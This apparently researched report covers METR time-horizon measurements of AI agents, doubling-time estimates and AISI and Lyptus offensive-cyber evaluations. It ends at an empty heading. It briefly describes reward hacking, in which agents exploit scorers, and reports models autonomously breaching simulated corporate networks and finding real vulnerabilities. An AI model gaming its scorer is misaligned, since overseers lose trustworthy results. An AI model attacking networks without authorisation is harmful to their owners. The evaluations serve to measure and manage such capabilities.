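# Will AI's ability to do long tasks alone keep growing exponentially for another year, and what would that do to the production of code?

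## What does it mean to say that AI's ability to work alone grows exponentially?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a terminal, files and a browser, to work through a task in many steps without help. Since 2019, the length of the software tasks that agents can finish, measured by the time a skilled person would need, has grown roughly exponentially, meaning it doubles at roughly regular intervals. The doubling time was about seven months from 2019 to 2025, and the latest estimate is under four months. If the doubling continues through December 2027, agents will finish software projects that now take a programmer weeks or months. That would change how much code exists, and perhaps also how well it works and how easily attackers can break it.

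Most of the evidence comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, meaning the most capable models at a given date. METR's measure is the time horizon, which people often quote and misread, so the explanation below starts with a single task.

### From one task to a curve

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) describes a task called munge_data. The agent receives data in JSON, a common text format for structured data, along with example files that show the same sort of data in a different layout. It has to infer the conversion rules from the examples and write a script in the programming language Python that applies them. Like a programmer, it can open the files, draft a script, run it, compare the output with the examples and correct what does not match. The task takes a skilled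 person 56 minutes. This is the task's human time, which METR uses to measure how hard a task is.

Other tasks in the collection are far shorter or far longer. Picking out the shell script from a list of four file names takes a person three seconds. Finding a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. A person needs eight hours to write custom code for graphics processors that makes a tool for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster.

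To get from such tasks to one number per model, METR first measures how long the tasks take people. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and has them do the tasks as fast as they can. Kwa and colleagues drew on more than 800 of these attempts, totalling 2,529 hours of work. The human time of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which gives one very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary mean would. Where METR has no usable timings, as with most long tasks, it relies on estimates. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the version of the test published in January 2026, people had been timed on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

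Next the agent attempts every task several times, eight in the original study and six in METR's more recent practice. A program scores each run, and METR converts the score to a pass or a fail. For tasks with a sliding score, such as how fast the finished code runs, the pass mark is a level that represents human performance. Reviewers also look for reward hacking, in which an agent scores well by exploiting the scorer instead of doing the task. This process gives a success rate for each task, and for every model the rate falls as the time humans need for the task rises. METR fits a smooth falling curve to these rates, and the human time at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% time horizon.

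### The formula

The curve rests on the odds of success, which are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. METR assumes that the natural logarithm of the odds falls in a straight line each time the human time *t* doubles:

log-odds of success = *a* − *b* · log₂(*t*)

A higher *a* means a more capable model. The slope *b* is how much the log-odds of success fall each time the task's length doubles. At a 50% chance of success the odds are even and their logarithm is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(*a*/*b*). At 80% the odds are four to one, with a natural logarithm of 1.386, so the 80% horizon is 2^((*a* − 1.386)/*b*). The 50% horizon is therefore 2^(1.386/*b*) times as long as the 80% horizon, and this ratio is larger when the curve is flatter (*b* is smaller).

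For example, in a note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at 11 hours 59 minutes. The model's 80% horizon is about 1 hour 10 minutes. The ratio between the two is a little over ten, which gives a *b* of about 0.41 and, with time in minutes, an *a* of about 3.9. Each doubling of human time therefore cuts the odds of success by about a third. The curve gives the model an 82% chance of success on a 56-minute task such as the JSON script, and a 56% chance on an eight-hour task.

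The straight line relating task length to difficulty is an assumption, and it fits some task lengths better than others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, allowed the line to curve and found it nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Longer tasks in that range were hardly more difficult for the models, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

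The same model has a time horizon of half a day at a 50% success rate and about an hour at 80%, and which figure matters depends on how serious a failure would be. A 50% success rate can be enough for someone who can easily check the result and run the agent again, but others will need the 80% figure or a stricter one. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. The choice of success rate has made little difference to the measured growth so far. Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days and the 80% horizon every 204.

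### What the time horizon does not measure

A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person 12 hours, not to how long the agent runs. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, in part because they often write in one go what a person would write in stages. A thousand separate one-hour problems still count as one-hour tasks, because by a long task METR means work that can't be split up, such as debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes a new fault.

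Whether an agent succeeds at a task as long as its 50% horizon depends a great deal on which task it gets. METR looked at how an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The human times also come from people who are new to the project. They get the same instructions as the agent, so METR compares them to a new hire or a freelance contractor. When Kwa and colleagues tested some real changes to METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and the agents' results were consistent with the contractors' times. An agent with an eight-hour horizon may therefore be doing work that someone who knows the code base would finish in an hour or two.

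The horizon is measured on a narrow range of tasks, mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. Most jobs involve dealing with other people and aiming at results that no program can score.

That last limit is connected to how developers train the models. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, each attempt gets a score, and training adjusts the model towards the attempts that scored well. This requires an enormous number of scores that are quick and cheap to produce and hard to game. Verifiable tasks, whose results a program can check quickly, provide such scores. Code is the standard example, since a program can run tests on it. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*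 (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to show, as in choosing a new research direction. METR built its original suite entirely from automatically scored tasks. Its horizons therefore describe the kind of work on which this training does best, and a forecast based on them applies mainly to that kind of work.

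### What another year would add

If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows in a year by a factor of 2^(12/*d*), so small differences in *d* have large effects. Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 7 months for 2019 to 2025, which gives a factor of about 3.3 a year. METR's January 2026 version of the estimate was 4.3 months for the models since 2023, which gives about 6.9. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), lowered it to 3.6 months, which gives about 10. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relies on a report in The Information for the contents of that update. According to the same report, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

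The starting point also matters. METR's older suite could reliably measure horizons only up to sixteen hours, a limit frontier models had reached by May 2026. The figure in the November reports is forty hours, a working week.

| Doubling time | Growth in 12 months | From 16 hours | From 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 53 hours | 131 hours |
| 4.3 months | 6.9 times | 111 hours | 277 hours |
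| 3.6 months | 10.1 times | 161 hours | 403 hours |

*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, counts 167 hours to a working month. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, in a year it would grow from 16 hours to almost a working month, or from 40 hours to nearly two and a half months. If it doubles every 7 months, it would grow from 40 hours to more than three working weeks. METR's January 2026 version also gave a shorter doubling time of about 2.9 months for models since 2024 alone, which would multiply the horizon by about 17 in a year.

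These horizons are the task lengths at which a model succeeds 50% of the time. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon was ten times shorter. If that gap persists, the 80% horizon would reach any given length about a year after the 50% horizon with a doubling time of 3.6 months, and almost two years after it with a doubling time of 7 months. If models finish month-long tasks half the time in late 2027, they would not finish them 80% of the time until late 2028 or 2029. Kwa and colleagues found a smaller gap among earlier models, a factor of four to six, which would shorten the delay.

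### Exponential growth or the start of an S-curve

There is a simple reason why steady technical progress might produce exponential growth in this measure. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) sets it out for a task of *n* independent steps, each of which goes wrong with probability *ε*. The agent succeeds only if every step goes right, which happens with probability (1 − *ε*)^*n*. The longest task that it completes with probability *q* then has

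*n* = log(*q*) / log(1 − *ε*) ≈ −log(*q*) / *ε*

steps. With one error in a hundred steps, an agent has an even chance on a task of 69 steps. With one in two hundred, it manages 138. Every halving of the error rate doubles the horizon. Error rates typically fall as a power of the computing power that goes into training, and computing power has itself grown exponentially, so the error rate falls by a constant factor each year and the horizon rises by a constant factor. A model that goes from 99% to 99.5% reliability per step has hardly changed by one measure and has doubled by the other.

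Real agents do not fit the model exactly. If errors occurred at a constant rate, the 50% horizon would be about 3.1 times the 80% horizon, but METR measures much higher ratios. Agents may become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. Or tasks of equal length may differ so much in difficulty that the hard ones account for most of the failures, as the GPT-5 results would suggest. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that a comparison across tasks cannot distinguish between these explanations. In either case, the horizon can keep doubling for as long as the error rate keeps halving, and it will stop growing if the error rate stops falling.

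Growth towards a ceiling follows an S-curve, which looks almost exactly like an exponential at first, then bends and levels off. Suppose an exponential trend stands at 16 hours today and will reach 161 hours in a year. An S-curve with the same early growth and a ceiling of 160 hours would stand at 14.5 hours today, only 9% lower. METR's confidence intervals often span a factor of two in each direction, so we couldn't tell the two apart from a single measurement. A year later, the S-curve would be at 80 hours, half the exponential figure. With a ceiling of 1,000 hours, today's gap would be under 2%.

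METR does not fit an S-curve to its data because tiny changes in the early points would move the estimated ceiling a lot. It compared an exponential with a straight line and with a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, and the exponential fitted much better than either for models released between 2019 and March 2025. METR had seen no sign of slowing by the spring of 2026, and according to Faisal's account of the November update, the trend still holds. This is good evidence against a ceiling close to the present horizon but very weak evidence against one ten times higher, which is about where a doubling every 3.6 months would lead by the end of 2027. The curve so far is compatible with either a stall within the year or continued growth, so a case for either has to come from what drives the growth, such as computing power, training methods and money.

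## How fast has the growth been up to the end of 2026?

METR's estimate of the doubling time has fallen from seven months to 4.3 and then to 3.6, which suggests that growth keeps getting faster. But part of the drop comes from changes METR made to the tasks and to the period each estimate covers.

### From seven months to four

The March 2025 estimate covers frontier models since OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019. After METR added models from the eight months after that estimate, the doubling time for the whole period was 196 days, with a confidence interval of 162 to 223 days.

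In January 2026 METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or agents could easily cheat. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR then re-estimated the horizons of 14 models.

On the new tasks, the doubling time for the whole period since 2019 was again 196 days, although METR had to reuse its old figures for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The doubling time of 4.3 months (131 days, with an interval of 107 to 161) applies only to models since 2023. On the old tasks, those models had a doubling time of 165 days, with an interval of 129 to 211. About 30 of the 65 days between the 196-day and 131-day estimates therefore come from leaving out the years before 2023, and about 35 come from the change of tasks.

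New tasks can change the measured growth rate because they do not affect all models equally. On the new suite, the horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%, which makes the measured growth faster. METR thinks the added tasks differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, and considers the new suite better. Still, nobody has defined the full range of work such a suite should represent, so neither figure is the true rate.

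For models since 2024 alone, the doubling time was 109 days on the old tasks and 89 on the new. METR gave no interval for either.

### The old suite runs out

In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of about 12 hours, more than twice that of a model Anthropic had released ten weeks earlier. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for this estimate. At one doubling every 3.6 months, it would take 13 months to go from the bottom of that interval to the top.

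| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h |

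All six figures come from the January 2026 suite. METR calculated the first five before 3 March 2026, when it corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, so the sixth is not strictly comparable with the others.

The intervals widen towards the bottom of the table because the suite had too few hard tasks. To estimate the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs many tasks that the model fails. The suite had 19 software engineering tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, which left few failures to base the estimate on.

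On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with the warning about horizons above 16 hours. It listed Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 among the recent models without a horizon estimate. The old series therefore ends in the spring of 2026, when horizons were growing fastest.

### The November 2026 update

METR's update of 20 November continues the series with a new suite of tasks. Some would take people far longer than any in the old suite, and some are more open-ended, Newsroom America reports. A few of the open-ended tasks call for judgment, on which models still do worse than people.

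Timing people on week-long tasks is slow and expensive, and according to Faisal, most of the human times behind the 3.6-month doubling and the working-week horizon are estimates. Errors in these estimates affect the horizon more than the growth rate. If every long task takes half as long as METR thinks, every recent horizon halves, but the time between doublings stays about the same. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tried several ways of treating the human times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, while a systematic error in the times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

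The fall in the estimated doubling time from 4.3 months to 3.6 is weak evidence that growth sped up again during 2026, because the estimate depends on which models go into the fit. The 4.3-month figure was the January estimate for models since 2023. The January estimate for models since 2024 was 2.9 months, which is shorter than 3.6.

The individual horizons are also too uncertain to show whether growth has slowed. They rose from 12 hours in February to 40 hours in November, or one doubling every five and a half months. At one doubling every 3.6 months, a 12-hour horizon would have grown to 75 hours in those nine and a half months. But the interval for the February figure, from Claude Opus 4.6, includes 6.4 hours, and growth from 6.4 to 40 hours would match the 3.6-month doubling time. The two figures also come from different suites.

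The 80% horizon of the newest models is even less certain. If the working week METR reported in November refers to 50% success, as its main figures do, and the 50% horizon is the usual four to ten times the 80% horizon, the 80% horizon would be between 4 and 10 hours. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a much higher estimate, 26.7 hours for frontier models on 1 September 2026, and argues that such extrapolations greatly overstate what AI does in real work. The estimate comes from converting scores on another index into METR horizons. With the usual ratios, it would imply a 50% horizon of more than 100 hours, at least two and a half times what METR reported. METR's figure is the better guide because it comes from agents attempting long tasks.

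### The Epoch Capabilities Index

That reconstruction is based on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) a score of 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) a score of 150.

The ECI also rose faster after 2024. In September 2024, OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length in writing before they answer. Since then the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without this ability. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, which split the data by date instead of model type, gave about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 after.

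Some models have both an ECI score and a time horizon, so the two measures can be compared. From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, the ECI rose from 126.2 to 150.0 while the horizon doubled six and a half times, so one doubling corresponds to about 3.7 points. At that rate, an ECI gain of 6 points a year equals a doubling every 7.3 months, and 14 points a year equals a doubling every 3.1 months. These are close to METR's oldest and newest figures. This agreement makes it unlikely that METR's choice of tasks caused the whole speed-up, although both measures rely heavily on code and other work that a program can check.

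The ECI also covers part of the gap that METR's old suite left in the middle of 2026. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 in April and Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Opus 5, both released in July, beat that. The best score therefore rose by less than one point in a little over three months, when the trend would have added almost four. Growth paused in a similar way in 2025, when the best score rose by only 0.3 points between early August and early October, then by almost three points when Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November. Each score is uncertain by about three points in either direction, and a quarter is too short a period to show that growth has slowed.

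### Other kinds of work

METR found similar exponential trends outside software, machine learning and security, but the length of task that models can do differs by field. A model that can handle a day's programming may manage only a much shorter task in another field, even if it is improving there at a similar rate.

The speed-up since 2024 is harder to confirm outside programming and mathematics. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures: the ECI, METR's 50% horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems. Progress sped up on the first three but not on WeirdML, where a single straight line fitted the whole record best. One possible explanation is that WeirdML, though a coding test, gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies have not focused their reinforcement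 learning on such conditions. Another is that the test covers only about a year of models from before the speed-up, which may be too little to reveal a break.

### A change of slope, a step or noise

Reasoning models brought a jump in the ECI, but a single jump can't explain all the growth since. In December 2024 OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, scored 142.7, while the best model without reasoning scored 135.2. That lead was equal to more than a year of growth at the old pace of 6 points a year. If scores had gone back to that pace after o1, they would have reached about 151.5 by June 2026. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5, with an interval of 159.3 to 165.8.

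The time horizon gives a similar result with less certainty. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of one hour in February 2025. At one doubling every 196 days, the frontier would have reached 3.4 hours by the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 a year later. Its measured horizon was 12 hours, and even the lower end of the interval was 5.3 hours. But the starting value is also uncertain. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was near the top of its range, growth at the old rate would just reach the bottom of the range for Claude Opus 4.6.

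At first, noise was a reasonable explanation for the apparent acceleration. METR suggested in March 2025 that the horizon might have been doubling every three to five months since 2024, but this was based on only six data points, according to *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the January 2026 update. On METR's old tasks, the intervals for the growth rate over the whole period and since 2023 overlap so much that a constant rate would fit both. Later models and the ECI have made chance alone a much less plausible explanation.

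Epoch AI ran the most systematic test, fitting eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to each measure. It used the logarithm of the time horizon, so a straight line for that measure means exponential growth. To imitate forecasting, it fitted each curve to the AI models released up to some date, compared the predictions with the models released in the next six months, then added another model and repeated the process. Curves that overfit the older data do badly because they are tested on data that wasn't used to fit them.

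On the three measures that sped up, two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions overall. The reasoning line starts higher and is two to three times as steep. But on any single measure, several curves that steepen continuously did about as well, and the data up to April 2026 were not enough to tell which pattern was right. If the slope changed only once, the doubling time should stay near its present value in 2027, whereas on a steepening curve it would keep shrinking.

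They also leave the size and date of the change uncertain. When Epoch AI looked for a single break in each series instead of separating models by type, it found that growth in the ECI sped up by 90% in April 2024 and growth in METR's horizon by 40% in October 2024. April 2024 is five months before the first reasoning model. The companies were also expanding reinforcement learning and letting models use more computing power per answer around then, so the break can't be attributed to one invention.

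The time horizon may understate how much AI progress has sped up. Between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, the frontier crossed the range from 2 to 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks barely get harder as they get longer. Doublings in those years therefore required less improvement than later ones have, yet the horizon grew more slowly then.

*METR Time Horizons* expected growth to return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a large share of spending on computing power. There was still no sign of this slowdown in November 2026, when the doubling time was 3.6 months.

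### Whether a second speed-up began in late 2025

A separate claim, that growth sped up again in late 2025, comes mainly from METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, which included internal models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the assessment as finding that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

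A late-2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread by a pseudonymous writer, explains this without assuming that the frontier sped up a second time. The 2024 speed-up in the ECI came from OpenAI, whose models set most of the records at the time. Anthropic's models showed no speed-up in 2024, but their rate of improvement also roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so the frontier is not moving four times as fast as it was before 2024. On this reading, Anthropic benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI did.

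The scores of Anthropic's public models fit this account. They rose by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and by about 22 points a year from then to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The choice of end points can easily exaggerate such a difference, and one large model can produce much of it. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's models and found that a jump with the larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, also fits well. In its assessment, METR rejects a jump with no change in slope.

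For the industry as a whole, the capability indices show no second break. A METR note of 5 December 2026, which Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarises in Swedish, discusses the gap between these indices and progress in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI had published the prediction error of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Since early 2026 that error has fallen four to ten times as fast as it did from 2022 to 2025, depending on how one fits the trend. Neither the ECI nor the METR Capability Index bends at that point.

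The researchers tentatively suggest that a model's score depends on how well it predicts text and how well it uses a long stretch of writing to work towards an answer. Reinforcement learning improves the second. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, similarly says that large-scale reinforcement learning raised ECI scores a great deal while the prediction error hardly changed. OpenAI's models may have gained more from better prediction in 2026 and less from better use of long answers, which would keep their scores on the old trend. Faster progress in pretraining therefore does not by itself show that the time horizon has begun to double faster.

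## Is ability in security tasks growing as fast?

Two groups other than METR have measured time horizons on security tasks, using their own tasks and human experts. For models released up to early 2026, they found that these horizons grew about as fast as in general software, or somewhat slower. Since then, models have passed security tests almost as soon as testers could build them, and no published doubling time covers the newest models.

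### Why security suits AI agents

Security work includes finding vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker could use, and showing that they matter. The second task usually means writing an exploit, code that makes the software do something it should forbid. An attack on a company's network combines many such steps, as the attacker takes over one machine and works from there towards the important systems.

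Testers turn the shorter jobs into capture-the-flag challenges, which an agent passes by retrieving a piece of text, the flag, hidden behind a weakness in a small system. To test whole attacks, they build a cyber range, a simulated network of many machines.

In both cases a computer can confirm success almost at once, so security suits reinforcement learning for the same reason coding does. An agent can also check its own ideas as it works. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models, studied this in *More compute, more capability*. It gave agents increasingly large budgets of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Extra tokens helped most where agents could run code or test an exploit, but on a healthcare benchmark every model's performance levelled off within its usual budget.

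Repeated attempts also help in security, because an attacker needs only one way in. If an agent succeeds in 30% of its attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. The 50% horizon is therefore a better guide than the 80% horizon for an attacker who can retry freely. Retrying is less useful on a live network, where a failed attempt may alert the defenders.

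AISI sees AI's growing cyber ability as largely a by-product of general gains in autonomy and programming, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. If so, ability in security tasks should grow about as fast as ability in general software, and a slowdown in one would probably come with a slowdown in the other.

### Time horizons on security tasks

AISI's method resembles METR's. Its tasks include reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code) and attacking web applications. The times for more than a third of the tasks come from timing human experts, and the rest are expert estimates. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to compare old and new models, and reported 80% horizons, such as 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

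The other estimate comes from Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm that applied METR's method to offensive security with the help of ten professionals. The Decoder reports the results in *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

| Estimate | Work | Success rate | Doubling time | Growth in 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | Security | 50% and 80% | 8 months | 2.8 times |
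| AISI, February 2026, models since late 2024 | Security | 80% | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Lyptus, models since 2019 | Security | 50% | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus, models since 2024 | Security | 50% | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| METR's data as fitted by AISI, models since late 2024 | Software | 80% | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

The fairest comparison is between AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months for security and the 4.2 months it calculated from METR's software data, since both use the 80% horizon and start in late 2024. AISI's security estimate ranged from 4.1 to 5.0 months when it left out one model at a time, so the gap between security and software is too small to mean much. Lyptus's figures suggest slower growth in security, but they show the same speed-up after 2024.

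AISI's estimate fell from 8 months to 4.7 over one winter. Part of the drop may be a correction, because the earlier estimate relied on even fewer models.

The length of the horizon is harder to compare than its growth rate. Lyptus put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about three hours, a quarter of METR's figure for the same model, but it allowed only two million tokens per task. According to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the study, the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when Lyptus gave it ten million tokens to retry the tasks it had failed. Some of that gain may come from the second try rather than the extra tokens.

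The token limit also affects the growth rate. Until late 2025, extra tokens rarely helped, because models lost track of their work or could not recover from mistakes. AISI has found that since November 2025, frontier models can make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger. A fixed limit therefore holds back the newest models most. For models released in the year ending in mid-2026, AISI found a trend about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. If the same ratio applied to the 4.7-month estimate, the doubling time would be about 2.9 months. For frontier models, the larger budget raised the 80% horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14.

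Those 14 hours exceed the 4 to 10 hours that METR's November results imply for general software at the same success rate. But the two sets of tasks are not equally demanding. A capture-the-flag challenge has a definite, hidden answer, while METR's new suite includes open-ended projects. The 14-hour horizon is also an extrapolation, because AISI's longest task takes 12 hours.

AISI's suite ran out of hard tasks in the same spring as METR's. It has only six tasks of eight hours or more. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with the 2.5-million limit. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt with the limit, and the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed it. Both models were well above the 4.7-month trend, and AISI could not tell whether their results were a one-off jump or the start of faster growth.

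The 80% horizon was 14 hours in the spring of 2026. If it doubled every 4.7 months, it would reach about 270 hours by December 2027, which is more than a month and a half of full-time work. If it doubled every 8 months, it would reach about 80 hours. Both estimates depend on growth on short, self-contained challenges carrying over to projects of several weeks, which nobody has tested.

### From a weak network to a hardened one

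AISI's cyber ranges come closer to such projects. One of them, The Last Ones, is a small company network that takes 32 steps to capture, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 AISI reported, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI built the network with a route to the goal for models to find. The network had no active defenders, and the agent was not penalized for actions that would normally set off an alarm.

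A later version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. The later Mythos version also completed Cooling Tower, a range focused on industrial systems, in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier version had not solved it. With so few attempts, chance could account for much of the difference between the two Mythos versions.

Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The network keeps its corporate, management and research systems apart and has many of the protections security experts recommend, including automated ones on individual machines. AISI did not plant a route through it for attackers to find. It gave the agents a single objective, to gain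 administrative control of the research systems, and no advice on how to do it.

On 1 December 2026, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that GPT-6.2 Astra had solved the Zero Energy range in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs it completed, and a technical fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, never solved it.

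*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73 million tokens and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The five hours in the title of Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) refer to the fastest run, which cost about $50. Twelve successes in a row don't establish a 100% success rate, since a model that succeeds 78% of the time would have about a one in twenty chance of the same streak.

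AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards off. This matters for what a member of the public could do with them, but not for what the models are capable of. Other conditions made the task itself easier:

- A configuration error gave the agents more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login details, but they started roughly where an attacker with a foothold in the network would.
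- Nobody was watching the network or responding to the attack, so the result says nothing about whether a model could avoid detection.
- AISI had turned off one group of Windows protections that did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates.
- The network was small and had no cloud services or real users. As Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out, this leaves an attacker with fewer ways in but also with less to search.

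These conditions limit what the result implies for a well-defended company. They explain much less of the difference between the models, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same range. AISI acknowledges that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or better prompts. Even so, going from no successes to 23 in 23 completed runs within a few months is strong evidence of rapid growth.

It does not give a doubling time. AISI calls Zero Energy significantly harder than The Last Ones but can't say by how much, and it has not used its ranges to estimate time horizons. All three models also come from OpenAI.

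AISI considers its results consistent with OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity. A model reaches that threshold if, for example, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal. The rating led OpenAI to reserve the least restricted version for approved users.

### Unknown flaws in real software

Real software is a different test because nobody designed it to be solvable. In February 2026 Anthropic's red team, which tests the company's models for dangerous abilities, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 high-severity vulnerabilities in open-source software. The team gave the model standard tools and no special instructions for finding flaws.

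A language model can produce convincing bug reports much faster than anyone can check them, but Anthropic counted only flaws that it had validated. Its team concentrated on errors in how programs handle memory, which are easy to confirm because they often cause a crash, and human researchers checked the findings. The 500 flaws are therefore good evidence that the model can find real flaws of this type, but weaker evidence about flaws that cause no crash, such as a mistake in the rules for who may see which data. The count also comes from the company that sells the model, and a single total can't show how fast the ability is growing.

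Checking soon became the bottleneck. In a talk in early 2026, Carlini said he had several hundred crashes in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, that he had not yet reported because he had not had time to validate them. By the autumn, maintainers were dealing with far larger numbers, and the kernel project patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month, according to *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

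Growth is easier to see when different models attempt the same problems. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on FrontierCyber, its benchmark of challenges on real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% with Sol to 63% with Astra on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, elite. Both did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so Irregular's categories fit human ideas of difficulty better than they fit what these models find difficult.

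### Known patterns

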